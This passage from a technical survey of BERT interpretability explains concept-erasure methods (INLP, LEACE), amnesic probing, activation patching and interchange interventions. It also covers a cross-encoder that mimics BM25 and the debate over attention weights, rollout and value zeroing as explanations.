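The simplest way to remove a property is to delete the direction in which a probe finds it. Let $v$ be that direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product $v^\top h$ measures how far $h$ extends along $v$, so the part of $h$ that lies along $v$ is $(v^\top h)v$, which equals $vv^\top h$. Subtracting it gives

$$h' = h - vv^\top h = (I - vv^\top)h = Ph$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Nothing remains along $v$, because $v^\top h' = v^\top h - (v^\top v)(v^\top h) = 0$. Subtracting the part twice would reverse the property instead of deleting it.

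For example, if $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, their dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The part of $h$ along $v$ is therefore (1.2, 1.6), and the result is $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$. Every $h$ ends up on the line through the origin at right angles to $v$. This line is the nullspace of the probe, the set of states it scores as zero (apart from its constant term).

One projection is rarely enough to keep a new probe from recovering the label. Suppose plural states average (2, 1), singular states average (0, 0), and the probe uses only the first coordinate, so $v = (1, 0)$. After the projection, the averages are (0, 1) and (0, 0), and a new probe can use the second coordinate. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore repeat the procedure in *Null It Out*, calling it iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier, project the states onto its nullspace, then do the same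 with a new classifier until none beats always guessing the most common label. With two labels, each round removes one dimension.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on gender in GloVe vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy. INLP thus removes only what a linear classifier can find. When it is applied to BERT's hidden states, the non-linear layers that follow might still use the remaining gender information.

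### Removing a property with the smallest possible change

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) replaces the repeated rounds with a single formula. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean. One half of the proof uses the convexity of the usual loss functions, which ensures that replacing every state with the mean of its class never raises a linear classifier's average loss. When the class means are equal, the replacement states are all identical, so the classifier can only make one constant guess.

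It is therefore enough to remove the difference between the class means. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) does this with one ordinary projection, a method called mean projection, and obtains protection comparable to 35 rounds of INLP with less disturbance to the rest of the space. LEACE goes further by choosing, among all linear maps (with a constant term) that make the means equal, the one that changes the states least on average. For two classes, its formula reduces to

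$$h' = h - \delta \, \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the class means, $\mu$ is the overall mean, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the states vary together.

Suppose each state has two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Plural and singular states differ on average only in the first number, so $\delta$ points along it. Mean projection sets the first number to 0. LEACE gives $h' = (0.5h_2, h_2)$, which replaces the first number with the best linear guess from the second. This guess contains no linear information about plurality, since the average of $h_2$ is the same for both classes. The average squared change is 0.75 for LEACE and 1 for mean projection.

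However, LEACE only has to make the class means match over the whole dataset. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes this from removing a property within each class of the main task. Suppose plurals lie higher than singulars along some direction when they are subjects, and lower by the same amount when they are objects. With equal numbers of each, the overall means match, so LEACE does not remove the direction. A later layer that treats subjects and objects differently could still use it to recover grammatical number.

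### Amnesic probing on BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) used INLP to test whether BERT-base needs each of six linguistic properties to predict words. They removed each property from the final hidden states, passed the altered states to the prediction head, and counted how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, the words to be predicted were visible in the input, and BERT identified about 94% of them before any property was removed.

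Any large change to a hidden state can harm the output, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. Only damage beyond what this control causes counts as evidence that BERT uses the property.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words right after random removal (%) | Words right after removing the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
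| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use at this point in the model. A linear probe finds phrase starts with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common label, yet removing phrase-boundary information from the hidden states slightly improves word prediction. Earlier layers may still use this information. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words and intervened in lower layers, removing it did the most harm around layers 5 to 7.

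Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no relation to the effect of removal (rank correlation about 0.09 in absolute value, p = 0.87). But six properties are too few to rule out even a fairly strong relation, and the number of removed directions ranged from 22 to 738, which further weakens the evidence. With the damage caused by random removal subtracted, the figures in the table give a rank correlation of about 0.58, which is also compatible with chance.

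When words were masked, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from BERT's hidden states lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3% and on determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT often replaced function words with content words, for example "and" with "rotate". One would expect this if the removal had deleted the part of speech but left much of the context intact.

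### Removing too much or too little

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a probe rarely isolates the property it is supposed to find. In one of their tasks, a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another. Contradictions in the training data often contain negation words such as "no" and "never", so a probe for negation can learn to rely partly on signs of contradiction.

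Suppose the first number in a hidden state encodes contradiction and the second encodes negation. A classifier predicts a contradiction whenever the first number is positive, so it ignores negation. The ideal direction to remove is (0, 1), but the probe learns (0.6, 0.8) because negation and contradiction are correlated. Projection then turns (1, 2) into (−0.32, 0.24) and (1, −2) into (1.6, −1.2). The classifier correctly labeled both inputs as contradictions before the projection, but now it gets the first one wrong, and its answer depends on negation. A researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude from the drop in accuracy that the classifier had used negation from the start.

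Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the probe could reach perfect accuracy using only the property's own features. A tilted boundary may leave a wider gap between the two classes, and common training methods tend to produce wide gaps. To test this on real text, they trained RoBERTa classifiers on data in which the unwanted property never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. INLP should then have had no effect, but on the contradiction task it reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal. On two tasks with Twitter messages, accuracy fell below 60%.

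The random control would not catch this error, because random directions overlap little with the features that a tilted probe picks up. In a second, more helpful control, Elazar and colleagues added the correct labels back to the damaged states and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to at least 92.7% for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 73.8%, so removing dependency labels with INLP had clearly destroyed other information too.

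INLP can also remove too little of an unwanted property. In an artificial task, Kumar and colleagues found that stopping it early, when accuracy began to fall, could leave the classifier relying on that property more than before.

### Repeating the tests with LEACE

LEACE allows the same tests with far less damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated amnesic probing on BERT for three of the six properties. The table gives the percentage of visible words BERT still identified, compared with 94.1% before any removal.

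| Removal | Dependency label | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Random, same number of directions as INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Random, same number of directions as LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

For the first two properties, INLP did less damage than random removal, so the experiment failed to reproduce the earlier evidence that BERT uses the 45 part-of-speech tags. INLP needed more rounds this time and removed 765 of the 768 dimensions, which left little information in either condition. LEACE removed only 45 dimensions and did much more damage than its random control. This suggests that BERT does use these properties to predict words, but much less than the first study suggested. Removing dependency labels lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points instead of 87.

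The removal method also affects which layer seems to matter. Belrose and colleagues removed parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, again with visible words. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE did only mild damage up to layer 8 and the most at layer 11, where Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect. Probes read parts of speech best in lower layers, so removing a property may do the most harm at a different layer from the one where it is easiest to read. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words, the largest effects were around layers 3 and 12.

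LEACE does not fully answer Kumar and colleagues' objection. If negation and contradiction are correlated, sentences with and without negation also differ, on average, in their signs of contradiction, so $\delta$ also partly reflects contradiction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* discusses a variant of LEACE called SPLINCE, which equalises the means but preserves the covariance between the states and the labels of the main task. A researcher who uses it must know in advance which other information to protect.

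### Where grammatical number travels

Lasri and colleagues avoided some of these problems by choosing verb agreement, a task that BERT cannot solve without information about grammatical number. They used INLP to erase that information from the hidden states. Erasing it from the subject hurt performance up to layer 8, and erasing it from [MASK] hurt performance in the last layers.

They also found that BERT encodes the grammatical number of nouns and verbs in different directions. Deleting the directions learned from verbs did no harm when applied to the subject's hidden state, and neither did deleting those learned from nouns at [MASK]. This shows that the projections did not simply ruin every state they were applied to. It also means that a probe trained on nouns may identify the wrong directions for the masked verb.

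Lasri and colleagues blocked attention to trace the route between the two positions. Blocking it in a single layer had almost no effect. Over a range of layers, preventing [MASK] from attending to the subject lowered accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points, while preventing every token from doing so lowered it by up to 40, with the largest drop for layers 2 to 8. In the cabinet sentence, the grammatical number of "keys" would therefore reach [MASK] mostly through other tokens.

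### Swapping states between runs

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run, rather than deleting a property from it. It requires two sentences that differ, as far as possible, only in the property of interest, such as "The keys to the cabinet [MASK] on the table" and the same sentence with "key" instead of "keys".

1. Run BERT on both sentences and store all hidden states. Record the score difference $f = s_{\text{are}} - s_{\text{is}}$ for each, as $f_{\text{keys}}$ and $f_{\text{key}}$.
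2. Run the "keys" sentence again. At a chosen layer, overwrite the state of "keys" with the stored state of "key" from the same layer.
3. Let the remaining layers continue as usual and record the new score difference, $f_{\text{patched}}$.

The effect is the share of the original difference that the swap reproduces:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{f_{\text{keys}} - f_{\text{patched}}}{f_{\text{keys}} - f_{\text{key}}}$$

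If the value is 3 for "keys", −2 for "key" and −1 for the patched run, the effect is (3 − (−1)) / (3 − (−2)) = 4/5 = 0.8. Repeating the swap for every layer and token shows where the difference between "keys" and "key" matters. If Lasri and colleagues' results hold for this sentence, swaps at the subject should affect the prediction in the lower layers, and swaps at [MASK] should affect it in the top ones.

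The new state comes from a real sentence, so patching avoids the artificial vectors that erasure can create. But it transfers everything that differs between the two states. If the second sentence began with "The author", a change in the output might not be due to number. A swap that has no effect is also ambiguous, because another component may compensate. Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe this problem for the removal of attention heads in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. When two heads do the same job, removing either one may change little.

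### Testing a whole algorithm

An interchange intervention also swaps states, but it starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm the model follows. The hypothesis predicts the exact output after each swap. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$, and $z$. One hypothesis is that the network first adds $x$ and $y$, stores the sum at a location $L_1$, and then adds $z$.

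To test this, we run the network on (4, 5, 6) and store the state at $L_1$. We then run it on (1, 2, 3), replace the state at $L_1$ with the stored one, and let the network finish. If $L_1$ contains the sum of the first two numbers, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean the swap had no effect, and 15 would suggest that $L_1$ also carries the third number. If the prediction is right for every pair of inputs, the state at $L_1$ plays the same role in the network as the intermediate sum in the algorithm. A probe could not establish this, because it might find the sum at a location the network ignores.

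Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a BERT classifier that decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They generated test sentences from templates that combine words such as "every", "no" and "not", as in "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". A known algorithm from natural logic, a system for reasoning directly with sentences, gives the right answer. It first determines how matching words are related, for example that all stale bread is bread, then how larger phrases are related, and finally how the sentences are related.

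BERT classified 88.5% of the test examples correctly, and a recurrent network 46.3%. For each kind of phrase, Geiger and colleagues searched BERT for a location where swapping states changed the answer as the algorithm predicted. They found that BERT partially follows the algorithm, but they found no such structure in the recurrent network. A follow-up, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), also describes BERT as only partially representing the relation between matching phrases. The algorithm therefore describes this classifier only approximately.

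### A search model that approximates BM25

BM25 is a formula that search engines have long used to score how well a document matches a query. For a query with words $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ and a document $d$, the score is

$$\sum_i \text{IDF}(q_i) \, \frac{(k+1)\,\text{tf}_i}{\text{tf}_i + k\left(1 - b + b\,|d|/\ell\right)}$$

Here $\text{tf}_i$ is the number of times $q_i$ occurs in the document, $|d|$ is the document's length and $\ell$ is the average length. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is high for rare words. The constant $b$ controls the penalty for long documents, and $k$ controls how quickly repetitions lose value. In a document of average length with $k = 1$, the fraction is 1 for one occurrence, 1.33 for two and 1.82 for ten.

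Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, found a similar calculation in a 12-layer encoder of the BERT type. The model is a cross-encoder, meaning that it reads the query and the document together and computes one relevance score from the final [CLS] state. Lu and colleagues attribute parts of the calculation to four groups of components, with layers and heads numbered from 0:

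- Thirteen matching heads in layers 0 to 8 attend from each query word to the same word in the document and, more weakly, to similar words. The sum of these attention weights acts as a "soft" word count.
- The table of starting vectors contains the IDF values. One direction in it, the strongest in a standard matrix decomposition, has a correlation of −0.71 with IDF.
- Two heads, 8.10 and 9.11, copy information about the rarer query words to the other query words.
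- Four heads in layer 10 carry the results to [CLS]. Head 10.1 attends mostly to the rarest query words, head 10.10 to the most common ones, and heads 10.4 and 10.7 to those in between.

To find the heads, Lu and colleagues made pairs of documents that differ by one added word. For a query about Quebec, the added word might be another "Quebec" or a related word such as "Toronto". They then used path patching, which measures how much one component affects the output through another. They stored the activations for both documents, then reran the original document with one head's output taken from the altered version. Only the receiving component could respond to this change, and they held everything else at its original values. They then ran the original document once more with the receiver's new value inserted and measured the change in the score. Working backwards from the score, they traced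 the added word's effect to the matching heads. The same four heads in layer 10 mattered for both repeated and related words.

Lu and colleagues tested this account further by replacing the output of all thirteen matching heads with its average. The mean score for documents with an added query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4. This confirms that the model needs these heads, although removing thirteen at once could also harm other functions. They then edited the IDF direction for single words. Raising the value for "computer" raised the score of a document consisting only of that word, and reducing the value lowered it over most of the range tested. This is the most specific evidence, because the account predicted the direction of each change.

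Finally, Lu and colleagues used linear regression to try to reconstruct the model's scores from only the matching heads' attention and the IDF direction. Over 12 search datasets, the median correlation with the real scores was 0.84, compared with 0.46 for ordinary BM25. But the regression had an advantage, because they fitted its weights to the model's scores separately for each query length. A correlation of 0.84 also leaves about 30% of the variance unexplained. The reconstruction's median NDCG@10, a measure of how well a ranking puts relevant documents first, was 0.43, compared with 0.50 for both the cross-encoder and BM25.

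Word matching and the weighting of rare words thus have good causal support, but the evidence for the length penalty is weaker. In longer documents, the matching heads' attention to document words rose while the relevance score fell, so some later step must reverse the signal. Lu and colleagues did not examine the feed-forward blocks, where this might happen. They also note that other word-matching formulas might describe the model as well as BM25 does.

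### Readable before causal

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examined when during training a property that can be read from the hidden states begins to affect the output. The main experiment used Pythia, a family of decoders with public copies saved at different points in training. Xun tested six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points each. In every case, a linear probe learned to read the answer to a simple task from the hidden states. Xun then added the probe's direction to the hidden states and compared the effect on the output with that of random directions of the same length.

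From the first point tested, 1,000 steps into training, the probes scored at least 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage, adding the direction had no more effect than adding a random one. In four early cases it pushed the output away from the right answer, and it helped in only one, the largest model at step 8,000. A smaller test on two sizes of OLMo-2, also a decoder, gave similar but weaker results.

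Xun describes the representations as becoming readable before they become causal. There is good evidence that they become readable, but in most of these models the direction never had a reliable effect, even at the end of training. The measurements were also too coarse to detect small effects in the largest models.

More importantly, the experiment tested the probe's direction, which may differ from the direction the model uses. The formula for LEACE shows how the two can differ. It measures the property along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which takes correlations into account, but changes the state along $\delta$, the difference between the class means. A probe learns a direction like $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Adding it to a hidden state may produce a change that rarely occurs in real text, and the later layers may not respond to it even if they use the property. Swapping in states from real inputs would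 be a better test of use. Xun's experiment would also need to be repeated on encoders before its result could apply to them.

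## What attention weights do and do not show

For each token $i$, each attention head in each layer computes a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, and the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of token $j$'s vector in that average. The cabinet sentence has eleven tokens, so each head produces 121 weights, and the 144 heads of BERT-base produce 17,424 in a single run. Heat maps of these weights are popular because the model computes the weights anyway, and they seem to show which words it relies on.

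An attention weight of 0.73 from [MASK] to "keys" is weaker evidence than it looks that "keys" affects the prediction. The value vector for "keys" may be very short, so it adds little to the head's output even at a high weight. After the first layer, that vector also contains information from other words, because earlier heads have changed the hidden state it is computed from. The effect on the prediction also depends on the other heads and on all later layers.

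### Heads that follow grammatical relations

Some heads nevertheless follow a recognisable pattern. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) tested all of BERT-base's heads on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. It used each head as a classifier that needs no training, taking the other word with the highest attention weight as the prediction for each word and ignoring [CLS] and [SEP]. The baseline always picked the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word, using the best distance for each grammatical relation.

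| Relation | Best head (% correct) | Best fixed distance (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Article and its noun ("the", "keys") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary and its verb ("was", "written") | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Preposition and its object ("to", "cabinet") | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun and the noun it modifies | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
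| All relations | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The large gaps are hard to explain by chance, even though each figure comes from the best of 144 heads. But no single head does well on grammar as a whole. The cabinet sentence depends on the relation between subject and verb, which the best head identifies correctly only 58.5% of the time. BERT predicts the correct verb form much more often than that, so its prediction probably does not depend on one head finding the subject.

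Clark and colleagues also trained a small parser on the attention weights from all heads together. It attached 61% of words correctly, and 77% when it could also use GloVe vectors to weight the heads differently for different words. A parser with GloVe vectors and word distances but no attention reached 58%, and one with GloVe vectors and attention from a BERT whose layers had random weights reached 30%. Attention weights therefore contain a good deal of grammatical information, spread over many heads.

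### Why so much attention goes to [SEP]

In layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention goes to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues measured this on Wikipedia passages of mostly 128 tokens. [SEP] occurs twice in each passage, so it would receive about 1/64 of the attention if the heads attended to every token equally.

Clark and colleagues suggest that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. The weights from each token must add up to 1, so a head must still attend to something when the relation it follows is absent. [SEP] is always available because every input contains it and the training program never masks it. The direct-object head fits this account, since objects attend to their verbs while words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Another possible explanation is that [SEP] collects information about the whole passage for other heads to use, but heads at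 [SEP] put over 90% of their attention on the two [SEP] tokens, so they can hardly collect much from the rest of the text.

To test the idea, Clark and colleagues computed how much the masked-word loss would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, changes in attention to [SEP] had very little effect. This is good evidence that [SEP] adds little to the result, but attention to it may still be useful, because in a real run any weight taken from [SEP] has to go to other tokens, and that could change the output much more.

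The formula for attention scores suggests how a head could treat [SEP] as a default. Bonino, Ghione and Cirrincione (2025), in *The Geometry of BERT*, expand the product of query and key, including the constant vectors $b_Q$ and $b_K$ that BERT adds to them:

$$(W_Q h_i + b_Q) \cdot (W_K h_j + b_K) = h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j + b_Q^\top W_K h_j + c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the same for every token $j$, so the softmax cancels it. The term $b_Q^\top W_K h_j$ gives each token $j$ a default score that does not depend on which token is attending to it. Suppose this score, after scaling, is 4 for [SEP] and 0 for the ten other tokens. If no token matches the query, [SEP] receives a weight of 0.85. If one of the other tokens matches and scores 7, it receives 0.95, and the weight on [SEP] falls to 0.05. Bonino and colleagues studied a BERT fine-tuned on coronavirus RNA, so it is an open question whether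 heads trained on ordinary text use the term this way.

### How much single heads matter

A model may not need a head even if the head follows a grammatical relation. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, fine-tuned BERT-base to judge entailment between sentences, then removed individual heads by setting their output to zero. Removing one head usually changed accuracy very little. Keeping only the best head in a layer and removing the other eleven changed accuracy by between −0.96% and +0.10%, depending on the layer, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

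To remove heads from all layers at once, Michel and colleagues first ranked them. They multiplied each head's output by a switch $\xi$, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and estimated the head's importance from the loss $L$ as

$$I = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi}\right|$$

Removing about 40% of the heads, starting with the least important, caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, but removing more made accuracy fall sharply. Many heads are therefore redundant rather than useless, since the remaining heads can make up for losing some but not most. The right set of heads can also matter a great deal, as the thirteen matching heads did in the search model that approximates BM25.

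These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Clark and colleagues studied what BERT had learned about language, and a head that finds direct objects is evidence of that learning even if a particular task does not require the head. But a heat map of one head's attention is poor evidence of why the model made a prediction if the prediction stays the same without that head.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

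Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined whether attention weights explain individual predictions. Their models were mostly recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then apply a single attention layer. For a task with two classes, the output is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Their argument has two premises:

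1. If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how important each word is.
2. If they explain it, very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Otherwise the alternative weights would explain it equally well.

Jain and Wallace found that the weights often fail both tests. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the correlation between attention and the effect of leaving out each word was about 0.3. On posts about hockey and baseball, both correlations were around 0.1.

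The second premise is that different attention weights should produce different predictions. "Attention is not Explanation" tested this by searching for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the output by at most 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", yet both gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Such alternatives existed for many texts. Records of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them are decisive.

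The formula shows how different weights can give the same output. Suppose $\theta \cdot h_t$ is −4.6 at both "waste" and "was", because the recurrent layers have spread the negative meaning of "waste" to other positions. Any split of the attention between the two then gives a score of −4.6 and an output of $\sigma(-4.6) = 0.01$. Consistent with this explanation, Jain and Wallace found that the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65 when they used a simpler encoder in which each state depended on only one word.

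The first premise depends on the other measures being good standards, although Jain and Wallace themselves say these measures are not ground truth. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared several attribution methods and found they seldom agreed with one another either. A low correlation between attention and one of these methods is therefore weak evidence against attention.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but rejected their use of alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead overwrote the weights separately for each text, without showing that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be one explanation among several, so finding another does not make it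 false.

They therefore trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while making their attention as different as possible from the original. On film reviews, one such model matched the original F1 score (0.906 against 0.902) with an average difference in attention of 0.41, where the maximum possible is 0.69. However, the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found by changing the attention weights for each text separately.

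The alternative weights were also less useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without context. On film reviews, this network had an F1 score of 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with weights from the original recurrent model, and only 0.700 with weights from a model trained to produce different ones. The original weights thus contain information about which words matter for the task. On one of the four datasets, which covered types of anaemia, the alternative weights worked just as well.

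Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether an explanation has to be plausible or faithful. They agree that researchers should be cautious about treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction, since a second model can be trained to make similar predictions with different attention weights. This shows that the predictions do not determine the attention weights, but it does not show whether the original weights describe the original model correctly. Jain and Wallace's experiment is more informative on that point because it overwrites the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. It shows that the output can be insensitive to which hidden states receive the weight.

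None of these experiments used BERT, and their numbers do not apply to it, because BERT has 144 sets of attention weights instead of one and its output is not a single weighted average. Mixed hidden states are still a problem in BERT, and its twelve layers of attention probably make the problem worse. The attention-blocking experiments by Lasri and colleagues indicated that grammatical number reaches [MASK] mostly through other tokens, so a heat map of the attention from [MASK] would miss most of the route from "keys" to the verb. In the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal*, Singh (2026) still warns against treating attention weights as a faithful causal explanation.

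### Taking the size of the vectors into account

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, correct for the size of the value vectors. Let $u_j = W_O v_j$ be the value of token $j$ after the head's part of the layer's output matrix $W_O$. The head adds $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} u_j$ to the state of token $i$, so the size of token $j$'s contribution is

$$\|\alpha_{ij} u_j\| = \alpha_{ij}\|u_j\|$$

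If [SEP] has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1, it contributes 0.09. If "keys" has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5, it contributes 0.5, more than five times as much. A heat map of the weights would make [SEP] look like the larger contributor.

In BERT-base, the attention weight and vector length of [SEP] do tend to offset each other. Across Wikipedia passages, their rank correlation was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. [SEP] therefore contributes little despite its large weights, which supports the no-op account more directly than the gradients do. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that common words have shorter vectors than rare ones, but not systematically lower attention weights.

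*Quantifying Meaning with SCAPE-T* (Khovansky and Mukhanov, 2026) presents a score for the complexity of a text's meaning based on three properties of BERT's attention: how much goes to [CLS], how much each token gives to itself, and how similar the heads are. In pairs of one sentence from a technical Wikipedia article and one from a children's story, the technical sentence scored higher 78.5% of the time when the two groups had similar word lengths, 12.7 points better than the best competing measure. Khovansky and Mukhanov describe the score as diagnostic rather than as a causal explanation. They treat attention to [CLS] as a sign of sentence-level meaning, but [CLS] also tends to have shorter vectors where its weights are higher (correlation −0.34), so the score may work for a different reason.

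Vector length is also a limited measure because it ignores direction. If two tokens contribute (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each contribution has length 3, but they add up to zero.

### Following attention across layers

Attention rollout estimates how much of each input token reaches a given state after several layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the weights of all heads in a layer to get a matrix $\bar{A}^{(l)}$. They then mix it equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the part of each state that the layer passes on unchanged, and multiply the layers together:

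$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Suppose "to" attends only to "keys" in layer 1, [MASK] attends only to "to" in layer 2, and otherwise each token attends only to itself. Rollout counts the state of "to" after layer 1 as half "to" and half "keys". It counts the state of [MASK] after layer 2 as 0.5 [MASK], 0.25 "to" and 0.25 "keys". Rollout therefore shows an indirect route from "keys" to [MASK], although the attention weight between them is zero in both layers.

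Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer encoder trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, the correlation between this effect and the attention from [CLS] was 0.29 for the raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. But raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, so rollout's advantage depends on which layer's raw weights it is compared with. In a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) fine-tuned for sentiment, correlations with gradients were close to zero for both methods (0.09 and 0.13).

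Rollout leaves out the feed-forward blocks and the size of the value vectors, and it assumes that every layer takes half of a token's new state from attention. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much an attention block really takes from other tokens. The result depends strongly on what the calculation includes:

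| Included in the calculation | Share from other tokens in BERT-base (%) |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 |
| Attention weights and vector lengths | 85.2 |
| Attention weights and an equal share for the old state, as in rollout | 48.6 |
| Vector lengths and the actual size of the old state | 22.3 |
| The same, with BERT's rescaling step | 18.8 |

If attention supplies 0.19 of a token's state in each layer instead of 0.5, the route from "keys" through "to" would contribute 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.04, instead of 0.25. The low share also helps explain why removing heads often does little harm, although a small change can matter if later layers respond strongly to it. At [MASK], where the model has to infer the missing word from context, the share rises to between 19% and 30% in the middle and upper layers. These figures may not hold for ModernBERT, which rescales at a different point.

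Researchers still use rollout in 2026, but they make narrower claims about it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) interprets it as a description of how attention passes information on, not of how the hidden states develop. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies rollout to images, points out that it does not depend on which class has the highest score. Rollout would therefore give the same heat map for the cabinet sentence whether it was used to explain "are" or "is".

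### Measuring the effect of a missing value

Value zeroing avoids estimating the effect of each component separately. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced the method and tested it on encoders. To measure how much token $j$ affects token $i$ in a layer, one sets the value vector of $j$ to zero in all heads, leaves the attention weights as they are, and recomputes the layer's output for $i$. The score is the cosine distance between the original output and the new one:

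$$C_{ij} = 1 - \frac{h_i \cdot h_i^{\neg j}}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_i^{\neg j}\|}$$

where $h_i^{\neg j}$ is the output without the value of $j$. Suppose the original output at [MASK] is (3, 4). If zeroing "keys" turns it into (5, 0), the score is 1 − 15/25 = 0.4. If zeroing "cabinet" turns it into (4, 3), the score is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. "Keys" therefore has ten times the score of "cabinet" in this layer, whatever their attention weights are.

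Because the whole layer runs again, the score reflects vector lengths, the old state, rescaling and the feed-forward block. The method outperformed earlier ones in three kinds of evaluation, although the 2023 paper acknowledges that no gold standard exists for what happens inside a model. A value of zero may be unlike anything the layer normally receives. Two tokens that carry the same information can both get low scores, because each still supplies it when the other is zeroed. The score also measures only how far a hidden state moves, so a high score for "keys" does not show whether it makes "are" more or less likely. Gradient attributions, the main alternative to attention, start from the output for this reason.

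## Tracing an output back to its input words

An attribution gives each input token a score for how much it contributed to one output $f$, such as the probability of a class or the difference between the scores for "are" and "is". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines these contributions relative to a baseline input, which represents missing information. It compares this to how people assign blame by imagining what would have happened without the supposed cause.

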